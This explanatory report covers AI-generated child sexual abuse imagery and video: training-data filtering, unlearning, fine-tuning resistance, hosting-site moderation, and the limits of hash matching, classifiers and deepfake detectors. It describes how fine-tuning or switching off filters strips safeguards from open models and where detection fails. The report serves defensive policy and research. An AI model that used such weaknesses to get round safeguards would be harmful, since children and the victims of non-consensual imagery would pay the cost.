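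The third generation is weaker evidence than it appears. The company didn't disclose whether its training data contained adult content. Kamachee and colleagues infer that it did, partly from how people used the model, so that usage can't independently prove that the data made the difference. The counts come from one site and cover adult content in general, not abuse material. They also measure what people chose to build, not what the model could do. Creţu and colleagues point out that other researchers were still able to generate explicit images with the second generation.

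The comparison makes it likely that filtering discouraged this kind of use, but it can't show how much. Users also disliked the filtered model, and the company apparently relaxed its filtering in the next generation. A developer that filters carefully may lose users to one that doesn't, unless laws or customers penalise the latter.

### What changes when anyone can download a model

A closed service can combine filtered training data with checks on requests, outputs and accounts. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 2, an image model it released in 2022. Researchers still got some adult images from it, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people had used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. But keeping a model closed isn't enough. Around the start of 2026, users of another company's closed image-editing feature produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images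 in an hour. A company can tighten the rules on its own service after such a failure, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

An open model may come with a filter that checks its outputs, but the filter is separate software that users can switch off. Licence terms that forbid abuse are nearly impossible to enforce on private computers. Only safeguards inside the model itself still work after release, and fine-tuning can alter these too.

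Developers therefore need to test open and closed models differently. For a closed model, testers can send requests and examine the outputs, because offenders would do the same. For an open model, they also need to fine-tune it and test it again, because offenders would use a fine-tuned version instead of the original.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for signs of such precautions in the public documentation of ten popular families of open video models. They also contacted the developers and received one substantive reply, which the table includes:

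| Precaution | Model families whose developers mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering adult content from training data | 2 of 10 |
| Unlearning or resistance to fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Licence terms against non-consensual intimate imagery | 5 of 10 |

The most common precaution was therefore one of the weakest. Some developers may have done more than they reported, and the researchers read only English documents. But developers who tested their models after fine-tuning would have had good reason to report those tests.

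Outsiders may also learn little from a developer's claim to have filtered its training data. One developer wrote only one sentence about removing inappropriate content from its data. Its model accounted for about 62% of the adult derivatives researchers found on a hosting site and an archive of it, compared with 41% of other derivatives. Without knowing what the developer removed or how much the filter missed, outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users had added the missing abilities.

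Well-known products are no better documented. Kale and colleagues checked 14 widely used image and video generators, both open and closed, for a model card, a public document describing a model and its tests. Nine had one, but only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported tests concerning children and CSAM. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they have adopted or how well these work.

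### Unlearning and resistance to fine-tuning

Unlearning means removing a particular ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers typically adjust the model until a request for the unwanted concept produces something harmless, while checking that other requests still work. Some methods need only a written description of the concept, which is a major advantage for child safety because developers can't keep abuse images to train against.

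Unlearning often hides an ability without fully removing it, so unusual requests or a small amount of fine-tuning can bring it back. Kale and colleagues argue that when a model has learned from actual CSAM, the goal should be exact unlearning, which guarantees that those files no longer affect any output. Current methods for image models can't offer that guarantee.

Other researchers try to protect the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a user's words into numbers that guide the picture. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, write that existing defences struggle to resist deliberate attacks without making harmless pictures worse, and they propose altering the encoder. This could strengthen a closed service, but users of an open model can change the encoder, like any other part of the model.

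A more ambitious approach is to make the model resist relearning the concept. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Abdalla and colleagues (2025) developed a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on adult content. Each step is a small adjustment to the model after it processes a few examples. The protected model could still learn from harmless pictures. This matters because most people fine-tune models for legitimate reasons, such as matching a company's visual style.

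Resisting fine-tuning for 2,500 steps is progress over methods that fail almost immediately, but it is a modest barrier. The fine-tuning runs in Creţu and colleagues' experiment lasted 5,000 steps and took 16 minutes on one professional graphics processor. The models and tasks were different, so the defence would not necessarily fail within minutes, but the comparison shows that the field is still far from making fine-tuning as laborious as training a new model.

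It is especially hard to make a model resist fine-tuning for child abuse material. Many methods require the developer to train against examples of the harmful task, which the law forbids here. An ideal defence would let users teach a model about children or about adult sexual content, but not both. Kale and colleagues report that researchers have hardly explored such defences. They also say that existing defences focus on fine-tuning that changes the whole model and largely neglect less compute-intensive forms that adjust only a small part of it.

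Nearly all of this work concerns still images. A few research teams have tried unlearning on video models, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that the same algorithms apply because both kinds of model generate content by removing noise. That similarity is a good reason to test the algorithms on video models, but it doesn't show that they work there. Kamachee and colleagues also say that researchers are still working on practical ways to stop video models from relearning what was removed.

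| Safeguard | Tested on image models? | Tested on video models? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Yes, with stand-in concepts and by comparing generations | Two developers mention it, but neither reports how well it worked |
| Unlearning | Yes, in many studies | Yes, in a few studies |
| Resistance to fine-tuning | Yes, up to 2,500 steps for one method | Still in development |

Video models may also need a different balance of safeguards. Many can animate a photograph that the user supplies. If the photograph shows a child, the model may not need to have learned what children look like. Removing children from its training data would then achieve less than it does for an image model that works only from words, and removing sexual content would matter more. Checking uploaded photographs would also help, but only where a company runs the model.

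### Staged release and hosting sites

A developer can put off choosing between a closed model and an open one by releasing the model in stages. A small group tries it first, then the public uses it through the developer's service, and the developer publishes the weights only if no serious problems appear. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model on its own computers, where staff can see what customers are trying to teach it. This could reveal weaknesses that the developer's tests missed.

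Staged release takes time and money, which burdens a university group more than a large company. It also works only if the developer is willing to stop the release. Thorn recommends that companies keep a model on their own servers if tests show that it can produce abuse material and they can't fix it.

After release, most people find open models and their derivatives through a few hosting sites. These sites can't control copies on private computers, but they can make harmful versions harder to find. Thorn asks them to assess models before accepting them, or at least to require developers to describe their child-safety measures. Sites can also check uploads against lists of files that investigators have identified as built for abuse. These lists identify only exact copies, and the people who compile them may have to visit criminal forums, which carries serious legal and psychological risks.

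Enforcement by hosting sites has had mixed results. In May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, a leading site banned models designed to reproduce real people. The news outlet 404 Media called this a major blow to the trade in non-consensual sexual images. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site. That site's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

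In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched two major hosting sites for words that people often use to label models for non-consensual or abusive imagery, and found more than 29,000 results. Many of these models may be harmless, since some of the words are ordinary. The count is therefore a better measure of moderators' workload than of the number of abusive models. There are too many models to review one complaint at a time, so sites can't rely on users' complaints.

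### Are safeguards futile once one unsafe model is public?

Some people argue that a responsible developer achieves nothing if offenders can use another company's model. The history of the three generations partly supports this argument. When the second generation disappointed people who wanted adult content, they kept using the first, which was still available. An offender who already has a working model can likewise keep using it after a different company releases a safer one.

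Kamachee and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They compare the problem to online piracy, where people can always find illegal copies if they search long enough. In a 2023 study they cite, removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while abuse material has no lawful substitute. But the study shows that many people give up on something when it becomes less convenient, even if it is still available.

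How well safeguards work depends on who is misusing the technology. Many people who make fake nude pictures of classmates are teenagers with little technical skill. They use a ready-made app or a model that appears near the top of a search, and few would train a model themselves. Filtering, moderation and removing apps could prevent much of this abuse. Experienced offenders who share models and advice are much harder to deter, and safeguards on new models mainly limit how good their tools become.

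That limit matters more for video than for still images. Offenders already have open models that can make realistic pictures, so a new, safer image model would do little to hinder them. The videos that open models produce are still getting longer, more realistic and more consistent. If the developers of the next generation filter their data and test how their models behave after fine-tuning, offenders will have to stay with today's models or spend time and money adapting the new ones. If even one leading developer releases a much better model without these precautions, many offenders will switch to it.

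Voluntary restraint is therefore fragile, and developers who practise it may lose out to competitors. Legal duties could change this by making developers liable for carelessness. Arkansas, for example, passed a law in April 2025 that allows its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. For an open model, courts would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove in minutes is reasonable. Requiring developers to publish tests of how well their safeguards withstand fine-tuning would give courts, hosting sites and customers some evidence for judging this.

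## How are abusive still images detected, and what does AI generation change?

Companies detect abusive still images mainly through hash matching, which finds copies of pictures already confirmed as abuse, and classifiers, which can also flag new ones. AI generation makes companies depend more on classifiers, because a picture that a model has just produced is not on any list of confirmed images. It also means investigators must work out whether a picture shows a real child who needs help.

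### How hash matching works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With an exact hash, identical files always produce the same string, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. MD5, a common exact hash, produces a 128-bit string (Farid, 2021, *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*). Different pictures almost never share an exact hash by accident, so a match is strong evidence that two files are identical. But the method misses a copy that a website has resized or compressed.

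Perceptual hashing tolerates such changes because it records roughly what a picture looks like. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large open image dataset, describes a common version used to remove duplicates:

1. Convert the picture to shades of grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Use a mathematical transform to describe the small picture as a mixture of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
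3. Keep the values for the 64 broadest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each value above the median and 0 for the others.

Software then counts the positions at which two hashes differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. These invented hashes have only 16 bits, but the comparison works in the same way:

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the listed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture on the list | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 |
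| Smaller copy of it | 1011 0110 1100 0001 | 2 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1011 0010 1100 | 10 |

If the service treats a difference of up to three bits as a match, it catches the smaller copy and ignores the unrelated picture. With a higher limit, it would catch more of the heavily altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

Meta's open-source hash, PDQ, has 256 bits, and two hashes that differ in 30 or fewer count as a confident match. Random strings differ in about 128 bits on average and would almost never come that close, but pictures aren't random. The hash in *MONET*, for example, confused different objects photographed against white backgrounds. Farid warns that even one false match in 10,000 comparisons is too many for a platform with billions of daily uploads. At that rate, each billion uploads would produce 100,000 false matches. *Media Integrity and Authentication*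 (2026), a report on ways of verifying digital media, therefore recommends that people review possible matches.

Despite these errors, perceptual hashing transformed how abuse images are detected. Microsoft first deployed its version, PhotoDNA, in 2009, and Facebook, Twitter and Google later adopted it. Yearly reports to NCMEC rose from just over 100,000 in 2010 to more than 20 million in 2020, and NCMEC considers the spread of such tools a major cause of the increase.

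### Who maintains the lists

NCMEC and Interpol maintain databases of hashes, according to *STRIKE* (2026), a taxonomy of cybercrime. The IWF maintains another list, which held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, about 3.05 million of them for still images. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, 54 of its member organisations subscribed to the list that year. Companies can use the list without storing any abuse images, because nobody can practically reconstruct a picture from a well-designed hash.

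A hash list can include only files that someone has found and assessed. At the IWF, an assessor looks at each file and records its severity and, for most images, the age and sex of each child. Software then creates the hash. This process added 317,101 files to the list in 2025. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 14 assessors, supported by five people who check quality. The IWF also assessed more than 600,000 files from the British police's national database of abuse images that year, and many of these didn't qualify as criminal.

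Some images of real children never reach the list because assessors can't be certain of the child's age. The ages of 16- and 17-year-olds are especially difficult to judge, and assessors sometimes depend on police records of identified victims. In October 2025 the IWF began recording a separate "exploitative" category, which includes sexualised pictures that fall just short of the criminal threshold and pictures of people who are very probably, but not certainly, under 18. Assessors placed more than 72,000 images in this category in just over two months. The IWF plans to share the information with companies, which could protect many older teenagers but would also extend matching to pictures that nobody has shown to be illegal.

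Companies can't lawfully inspect the images behind a hash list, so they have to trust the people who compile it. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, includes this among the method's limitations. The concern is greater when matching happens on people's own devices. Apple announced such a system for iPhones in August 2021, delayed it after privacy groups objected and later abandoned it. The software would have matched any picture on the list, so users' privacy would have depended on who controlled the list.

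### How classifiers judge sexual content and age

A classifier can flag a picture that nobody has assessed before. In one design, a model scores the picture for sexual content and a second model estimates the age of each person in it. The software raises an alert if the picture appears sexual and someone in it appears to be a child. This approach needs no illegal training data, but it works poorly when faces are hidden, and it can mistake a family's beach photograph for abuse. Developers with access to confirmed abuse images can instead train a single model to recognise such images directly.

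Age estimates are least useful near 18, where small errors change the answer. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs that estimate age from faces. The best had an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photographs. If such errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a service would make these mistakes:

| True age | Estimated to be under 18 | Estimated to be under 25 |
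|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 16 | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |

A service that flags anyone whose estimated age is under 18 would miss about three in ten 16-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 would catch nearly all of them but also flag nine in ten 20-year-olds. Errors are probably larger in practice, because these figures come from visa photographs, which are clear and show people facing the camera. NIST found that errors were almost always larger for female faces. This is a serious weakness because nearly all the children in the AI-generated images that IWF analysts assess are girls.

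People in wholly generated pictures have no true age. Under British law, a realistic picture counts as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives. Classifiers and courts therefore both judge appearance, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a figure looks 17 or 19. An image generator that bans all sexual content can block sexual pictures without estimating anyone's age. The age estimate is then useful mainly for deciding what to report. But Thorn has found that ordinary pornography filters can miss abuse images, so a specialised classifier is still needed.

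### How developers obtain a classifier

Most developers can't hold abuse images to train a classifier, so they usually license one from a specialist. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide for potential customers, advertises one classifier for new abuse images and videos and another for text. The guide gives no error rates, and without a public benchmark, buyers can't easily compare products themselves.

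Other companies train their own, using embeddings of abuse images from their platforms or limited access to the images through a hotline. A third option is to develop a method on lawful material and leave the final test to an authorised organisation. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) uses this approach to find image models adapted to produce abuse material. The researchers never held abuse images or the adapted models, which stayed with authorised organisations. They also ran Thorn's software on the adult images they had collected from the internet and removed everything it flagged.

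Public moderation tools, which many small developers use, have often covered text better than images:

| Tool and release date | Separate category for sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation, September 2024 | Text only |
| Google's ShieldGemma 2 for images, March 2025 | None |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4, April 2025 | Text and images |

These entries describe the tools at release. OpenAI's tool scored images for general sexual content, but its category for minors applied only to text. One likely reason for such gaps is that developers can lawfully write many text examples but can't lawfully collect the corresponding images. Even where a tool lists the category for images, outsiders have no lawful way to measure its accuracy on real abuse material. In November 2026, OpenAI released a free CSAM detection tool, which could reduce small developers' dependence on general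 moderation tools.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

As with private messages, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alerts if abuse is rare. Suppose a service scans one million images, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive images (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 95 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its alerts are correct (its precision).

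The same classifier performs very differently where abuse images are more common:

| Abusive images per million | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |

A vendor's test on a collection with many abusive images can give a misleading impression of how the product will perform on ordinary uploads. Before buying, a company needs to know the false-alarm rate and estimate how common abusive images are on its service.

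Hash matching can have the same problem, as Amazon's scans of training data show. Amazon told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that human reviewers had checked the 1,098,047 possible abuse files it reported in 2025. They confirmed 4,376 and found that the other 99.6% were false positives, which Amazon retracted.

Amazon had chosen a broad matching threshold, but the number of false matches also depends on the size of the collection. A false-match rate of 0.01% across 11 billion files would produce about as many errors, or 1.1 million. Amazon's other reports were far more reliable. Its transparency report lists 26,500 confirmed reports for the year, which implies that all 22,124 reports from outside the training-data scans were among them.

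Human review is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive and can harm the reviewers. At 30 seconds per image, the 1,095 alerts in the example would take about nine hours to review. A service that scanned 100 million images a day at the same rates would need more than 900 hours of daily review. Kale and colleagues note that existing review tools can blur images to reduce reviewers' exposure. Companies can also rank alerts so that staff first see those with the highest scores or signs of a child in immediate danger.

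If a company skips the review, hotlines and police have to do it. The false matches that Amazon later retracted made up about 5% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025. Skipping review can also slow a criminal case. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open matched files without a warrant.

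A false alert can also do lasting damage to an innocent person. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. Human review didn't prevent the mistake, because a reviewer who sees only a picture may not know why someone took it. Services can reduce the damage by blocking a doubtful image immediately, closing the account only after a fuller review, and offering an appeal to someone who can consider the context.

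### Why hash lists lag behind generated images

The IWF adds realistic AI-generated abuse images to its hash list, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. This helps stop an image from spreading after analysts have found it, but it can't stop the first upload, and it does nothing about an image that its maker keeps or sends to one person. The 4,586 realistic AI images assessed in 2025 were equal in number to only about 1.4% of the files added to the list that year, but one adapted model can produce more images in a day than a team of 14 could assess in a year.

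Finding the model may therefore prevent more harm than listing its pictures one by one. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a method that feeds random noise into a model and examines its internal activity for signs that someone adapted it for abuse. The method never produces a picture, so a hosting site could use it to screen uploads without creating illegal material. Mai and colleagues say the method still needs to be extended to more types of model and made to withstand deliberate evasion.

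### Does the picture show a child who needs help?

A match with a known image often leads investigators to existing information about the victim. A new image usually doesn't, and an alert alone gives little help. *CaseLinker* (2026), which presents software for comparing abuse cases, notes that detection systems based on hashes reveal nothing about who made an image or who the victims are. Generated images add another difficulty, because investigators may have to work out what kind of picture they have before they know whom to look for:

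| What the picture is | Whom investigators may need to find |
|---|---|
| A photograph of abuse | A child who may still be in danger |
| A photograph of abuse that someone partly altered with AI | The same child, but with less reliable visual evidence |
| A new image of a known victim | A survivor who may need support, and the maker |
| An ordinary photograph that someone sexualised | The child in it, who may not know, and the maker |
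| A wholly generated image | The maker, but no child in the scene |

Even when a picture is proven to be AI-generated, a child may still need help. A schoolgirl shown in a fake nude, for example, needs the picture taken down, and whoever made it may be threatening her. Wholly generated images also create false leads, and an investigator could spend days trying to locate a room that doesn't exist.

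Software can't reliably determine whether a generated face belongs to a real person either. Mai and colleagues discuss a study of six synthetic face recognition systems in which software matched generated faces to real ones in every training set. When people checked the matches, they found some with no visible face and disagreed about whether others looked alike. There is no agreed level of similarity at which a person becomes identifiable. Features such as skin marks can also help identify people in photographs, but it is unclear whether they are reliable in generated images.

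### What synthetic-image detectors can and can't do

A synthetic-image detector estimates whether AI made a picture, while an abuse classifier estimates whether the picture shows abuse. The detector should flag a generated picture of a garden but not a photograph of abuse. Platforms should block abuse images whatever their origin, so they need the classifier to decide what to block. The detector is more useful to investigators and American prosecutors, who may need to establish whether an image shows a real child.

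It is getting harder for analysts to tell by eye whether an abusive image is AI-generated. According to Desmarais in *‘Infinite violations’*, IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if its creator left information about how they made it. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, and the other two kinds of evidence are often missing.

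Automatic detectors of fake images have performed much worse on pictures from the internet than on older laboratory tests. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024. It used a standard measure of how well detectors separate real from fake, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks, so one that had scored close to 1 would score about 0.55. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than forensic analysts. Detectors and generators have both changed since then, so these results don't show how accurate detectors are on the image models of late 2026. The test also didn't measure performance on abuse images.

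A detector with high accuracy could still be dangerous in an investigation. Suppose police have 10,000 abuse images, of which 500 are AI-generated, and a detector that labels 95% of each kind correctly. It identifies 475 of the generated images, but it also labels 475 of the 9,500 photographs as AI. Half of the images it labels as AI would then show real abuse. If investigators set those images aside, they could leave a child in danger, whereas mistaking a generated image for a photograph would mainly waste their time.

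In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a US Homeland Security unit was testing a commercial AI-image detector from the company Hive to help focus its work on real victims. Using a detector's scores to decide which files to open first is safer than using them to rule files out, provided someone eventually opens the rest. Investigators can also prioritize pictures that match a missing child or come from a suspect with access to children, whatever the score.

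## Why is AI-generated video harder to detect than still images?

A video contains hundreds of still images, and software has to combine its judgements of them into one decision about the file. Motion and sound can also change what the images mean. Hash matching and classifiers both work on video, but they cost more to run, and small error rates add up over many frames. Software that tries to recognise AI-generated video has done badly on video from 2026 models. Companies that run their own video generators have an advantage because they can check a request before generating a video.

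### Frames, motion and sound

A 30-second clip at 24 frames a second has 720 frames. If a platform received a million such clips a day, it would have 720 million frames to check, which would take 200 hours on a processor that scored 1,000 frames a second. Checking only one frame from each second of video would take about eight hours. Hive's *Image and Video CSAM Matching API*, the documentation for a commercial matching service, uses one frame a second to calculate charges. But sampling at this rate can miss a scene that lasts less than a second. Software can reduce this risk by also taking a frame whenever the picture changes abruptly.

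Software that checks a video one frame at a time can misread it, even if it checks every frame. An adult's raised hand could be part of a wave or a blow, and only the next few frames show which. Motion can also reveal that a video is fake, because an earring may change shape or a shadow may move the wrong way within a second, even when each frame looks like a good photograph.

A video's soundtrack needs its own check, because a filter that looked only at the picture would pass a video of a girl sitting at a desk while an adult off camera asked for her address. Text filters could catch the question in a transcript, but a transcript leaves out nonverbal sounds and how old a speaker sounds.

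### How platforms recognise a known video

The simplest method is an exact hash of the whole file, such as MD5, but as with pictures it misses compressed copies.

Another method computes a perceptual hash for each frame. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey of matching techniques, notes that these hashes don't record the order of the frames, and that one video can produce thousands or tens of thousands of them. A ten-minute video at 24 frames a second produces 14,400 hashes. Losing the order matters less for child protection than for copyright, because a frame from a known recording of abuse is illegal wherever it appears. The number of hashes is a bigger problem, since a service has to compare each one with a list of millions.

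A whole-video fingerprint summarises all the frames together. Meta's open-source version, TMK+PDQF, works as follows:

1. Convert the video to 15 frames a second, so that copies with different frame rates become comparable.
2. Describe each frame with 256 numbers, calculated in much the same way as Meta's hash for still images.
3. Average these numbers over the whole video.
4. Calculate further averages that give more weight to some moments than others, in repeating patterns of different lengths. These record roughly when things happen.

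The fingerprint takes up about a quarter of a megabyte however long the video is. Software compares the simple averages first and checks the timing only if the averages are close, which saves a lot of computation.

A summary of the whole video is good at finding a complete copy but poor at finding an excerpt. If someone puts 30 seconds of a known recording into a ten-minute compilation, the known part makes up only 5% of the frames and barely changes the summary. Scene-based matching divides a video wherever the picture cuts and hashes each scene separately. Thorn developed its version, called scene-sensitive video hashing, because existing tools mainly dealt with still images. In Hive's service, an MD5 match covers the whole file, while a scene match gives the start and end times of the matching part, so a reviewer can go straight to it.

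| System | Developer | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA for Video | Microsoft | Selected frames |
| vPDQ | Meta | Individual frames, and the share of them that match |
| TMK+PDQF | Meta | The whole video, including its timing |
| CSAI Match | Google | Segments of a video |
| Scene-sensitive video hashing | Thorn | Scenes |

These systems produce incompatible fingerprints, so a company that uses one can't search a list made with another. Nobody can convert the list, because a fingerprint doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the video. Someone has to process the original recording again. Few organisations may lawfully hold the recordings, so hotlines do most of this reprocessing.

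In March 2022 the Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that works against online child abuse, began a project with NCMEC, Google and Meta to do this. According to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, NCMEC and Thorn first reprocessed more than 220,000 known videos into formats that Google's and Meta's systems can use. The total has since passed 784,000, including 435,000 in 2025, when the project was also processing videos from earlier years. Other companies can use the new fingerprints only if they adopt one of the compatible formats.

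Researchers can at least compare hashing systems openly, because the algorithms work the same way on lawful videos. Tech Coalition's white paper *PHVSpec* sets out a benchmark that third parties can repeat and gives results for several systems.

Like image hashes, these fingerprints can't identify newly generated material, so companies also use classifiers and signals from users' behaviour, according to Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026). Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026) reports that customers of its detection software found about 5.3 million suspected files in 2025, of which 1.46 million matched known material and 3.8 million came from classifiers. These figures combine images and videos, and many of the classifiers' alerts could be false. The same software had 64 million video hashes and 6.3 million image hashes, but one video can produce many scene hashes,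 so these counts don't show how many more videos than images Thorn knows of, if any.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and a platform flags a video if any one of its frames is flagged. For a video with 300 frames whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000 would therefore flag about a quarter of harmless videos. For the 30-second clip with 720 frames, the figure would be 51%.

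Errors in a real video tend to repeat, because neighbouring frames show the same people in the same light. If the classifier wrongly flags a beige swimsuit in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. If all 300 frames were effectively the same picture, the false-alarm rate for the video would be 0.1%, as for a single image. If the video had ten distinct scenes, and the classifier was either right or wrong throughout each one, the rate would be about 1%. The rate for a real video would usually fall between 0.1% and the 26% expected if errors were independent. A platform can find it only by testing on whole videos, not from a vendor's error rate for still images.

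Correlated errors also make abusive videos harder to detect. Poor lighting that hides a child's face in one frame may hide it in all of them, so a classifier may miss the whole video. If errors were independent, a classifier that missed half of all abusive frames would still catch almost every abusive video, because it would have many chances.

Platforms can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flagged frame. In the example with 300 independent frames, requiring two lowers the false-alarm rate from 26% to 3.7%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.4%. Correlation between frames makes the improvement smaller, because false alarms then come in groups. Requiring more flagged frames also means missing more videos in which the abuse is brief.

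Another approach is to pool the scores, which means combining them into one number for the video. In this invented example, a platform samples 30 frames, one a second, and the classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1:

| Video | Frame scores | Highest score | Average of all frames | Highest average of three frames in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, with one misleading frame | One at 0.95, the rest at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
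| Abusive throughout, but dimly lit | All at 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Harmless except for three seconds | Three in a row at 0.95, the rest at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

A rule that flags any video with a frame scoring above 0.9 would wrongly flag the first video and miss the second. A rule that flags any video with an average score above 0.5 would catch the second but miss the third. Averaging the scores of three frames in a row and flagging anything above 0.6 classifies all three videos correctly, but only because the abusive scene lasts three seconds. If it lasted one second, the scores would be identical to those of the harmless video, and no rule for combining frame scores could tell the two videos apart without a better classifier or more frames.

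Some classifiers process several frames together, typically 8 or 16, so they can use motion directly. They divide the frames into small blocks that span both time and space, and learn how the blocks relate to one another. This takes a lot of computation. If the model compares every block with every other, eight times as many blocks require 64 times as many comparisons. A practical compromise is to run a smaller classifier on sampled frames and send only the suspicious parts of the video to the larger model.

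### Live video

A live stream has no finished file to check, and harm can happen before anyone reviews it. Matching can recognise a rebroadcast of a known recording, but not a new event.

The most studied failure of live moderation involved a terrorist attack. In March 2019 a gunman streamed 17 minutes of his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company said that the first user report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. In the following 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Its systems hadn't recognised the original stream, but they caught most copies once the company had a recording to match against.

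False alarms are also more of a problem in long streams. Software that checks one frame a second examines 3,600 frames in an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and these errors are independent, 97% of harmless hour-long streams would cause at least one false alarm. Requiring several suspicious frames helps, but the stream continues while the software collects them. A platform can delay every broadcast by ten seconds, which gives software time to act but is rarely enough for a person to decide. It could also pause a doubtful stream while someone reviews it. Wrongly pausing a stream does much less harm than wrongly reporting someone to the police, so a platform can pause on weaker evidence than it would need to make a report.

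Platforms can restrict who broadcasts live without having to recognise abuse. TikTok raised its minimum age for live streaming from 16 to 18 in 2022, and in 2025 Instagram stopped users under 16 from going live without a parent's permission. These rules protect children from viewers who pressure them during a broadcast, but only if the platform knows the children's ages, and they don't cover private video calls.

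Models can increasingly produce video while the user watches, which also makes detection harder. McDowell writes that Runway is moving towards more content generated in real time and that its safeguards need to keep pace. A service can withhold a complete clip until its checks finish, but it has to release the first seconds of a real-time video before the later ones exist. It can delay the video by a few seconds, stop generating if the risk score rises, and rely more on checks of the initial request and photograph.

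### Can software tell a generated video from a recording?

As with still images, the answer matters mainly to investigators. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested synthetic-media detectors on 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, as well as the still images described earlier. The material came from 88 websites, and people had flagged it as possibly fake during 2024.

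Open-source detectors scored 50% lower on these videos than on older benchmarks, compared with drops of 48% for audio and 45% for images. The best commercial detector labelled 78% of videos correctly, compared with 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings. Accuracy was lowest for video, even though trained analysts agreed with one another so often that the researchers thought at least 90% accuracy should be achievable.

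Detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which some faces were altered and others were real, because most video detectors assume that a fake is fake from start to finish. This is a serious weakness for child protection because offenders also use AI to alter recordings of real abuse.

Two larger tests from 2026 used current video models. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public or to a camera and made 2,420 imitations with seven models, including Google's Veo 3.1. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of disasters, conflicts and other public events and had nine models continue the scenes from their first frames, producing 16,056 fakes. Both groups removed the sound.

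| Test | Detectors' scores (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | Fakes that people recognised | Real videos that people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 0.44 to 0.70 for nine detectors | 53% | 76% |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.44 to 0.57, averaged over seven detectors for each video model | 60% | 72% |

Several of these detectors had performed very well on older material. One that scored 0.94 on a collection of face swaps scored only 0.50 on Shykula and colleagues' clips. All nine detectors in that test had been trained on a single dataset published in 2019, when fakes usually replaced a face in a real video. Today's models generate the whole scene, so there are no seams around the face for a detector to find. Some detectors scored well below 0.5 on particular models, meaning they rated real clips as more suspicious than fakes.

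Newer training data can help, but the benefit is hard to predict. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one current model. Its score rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial models, although it had not been trained on their output. Retraining on clips from a second model made almost no difference to the average, and retraining on clips from a third lowered it. Developers would therefore need to keep collecting clips from many models and retesting, which suits a specialised company better than a small platform.

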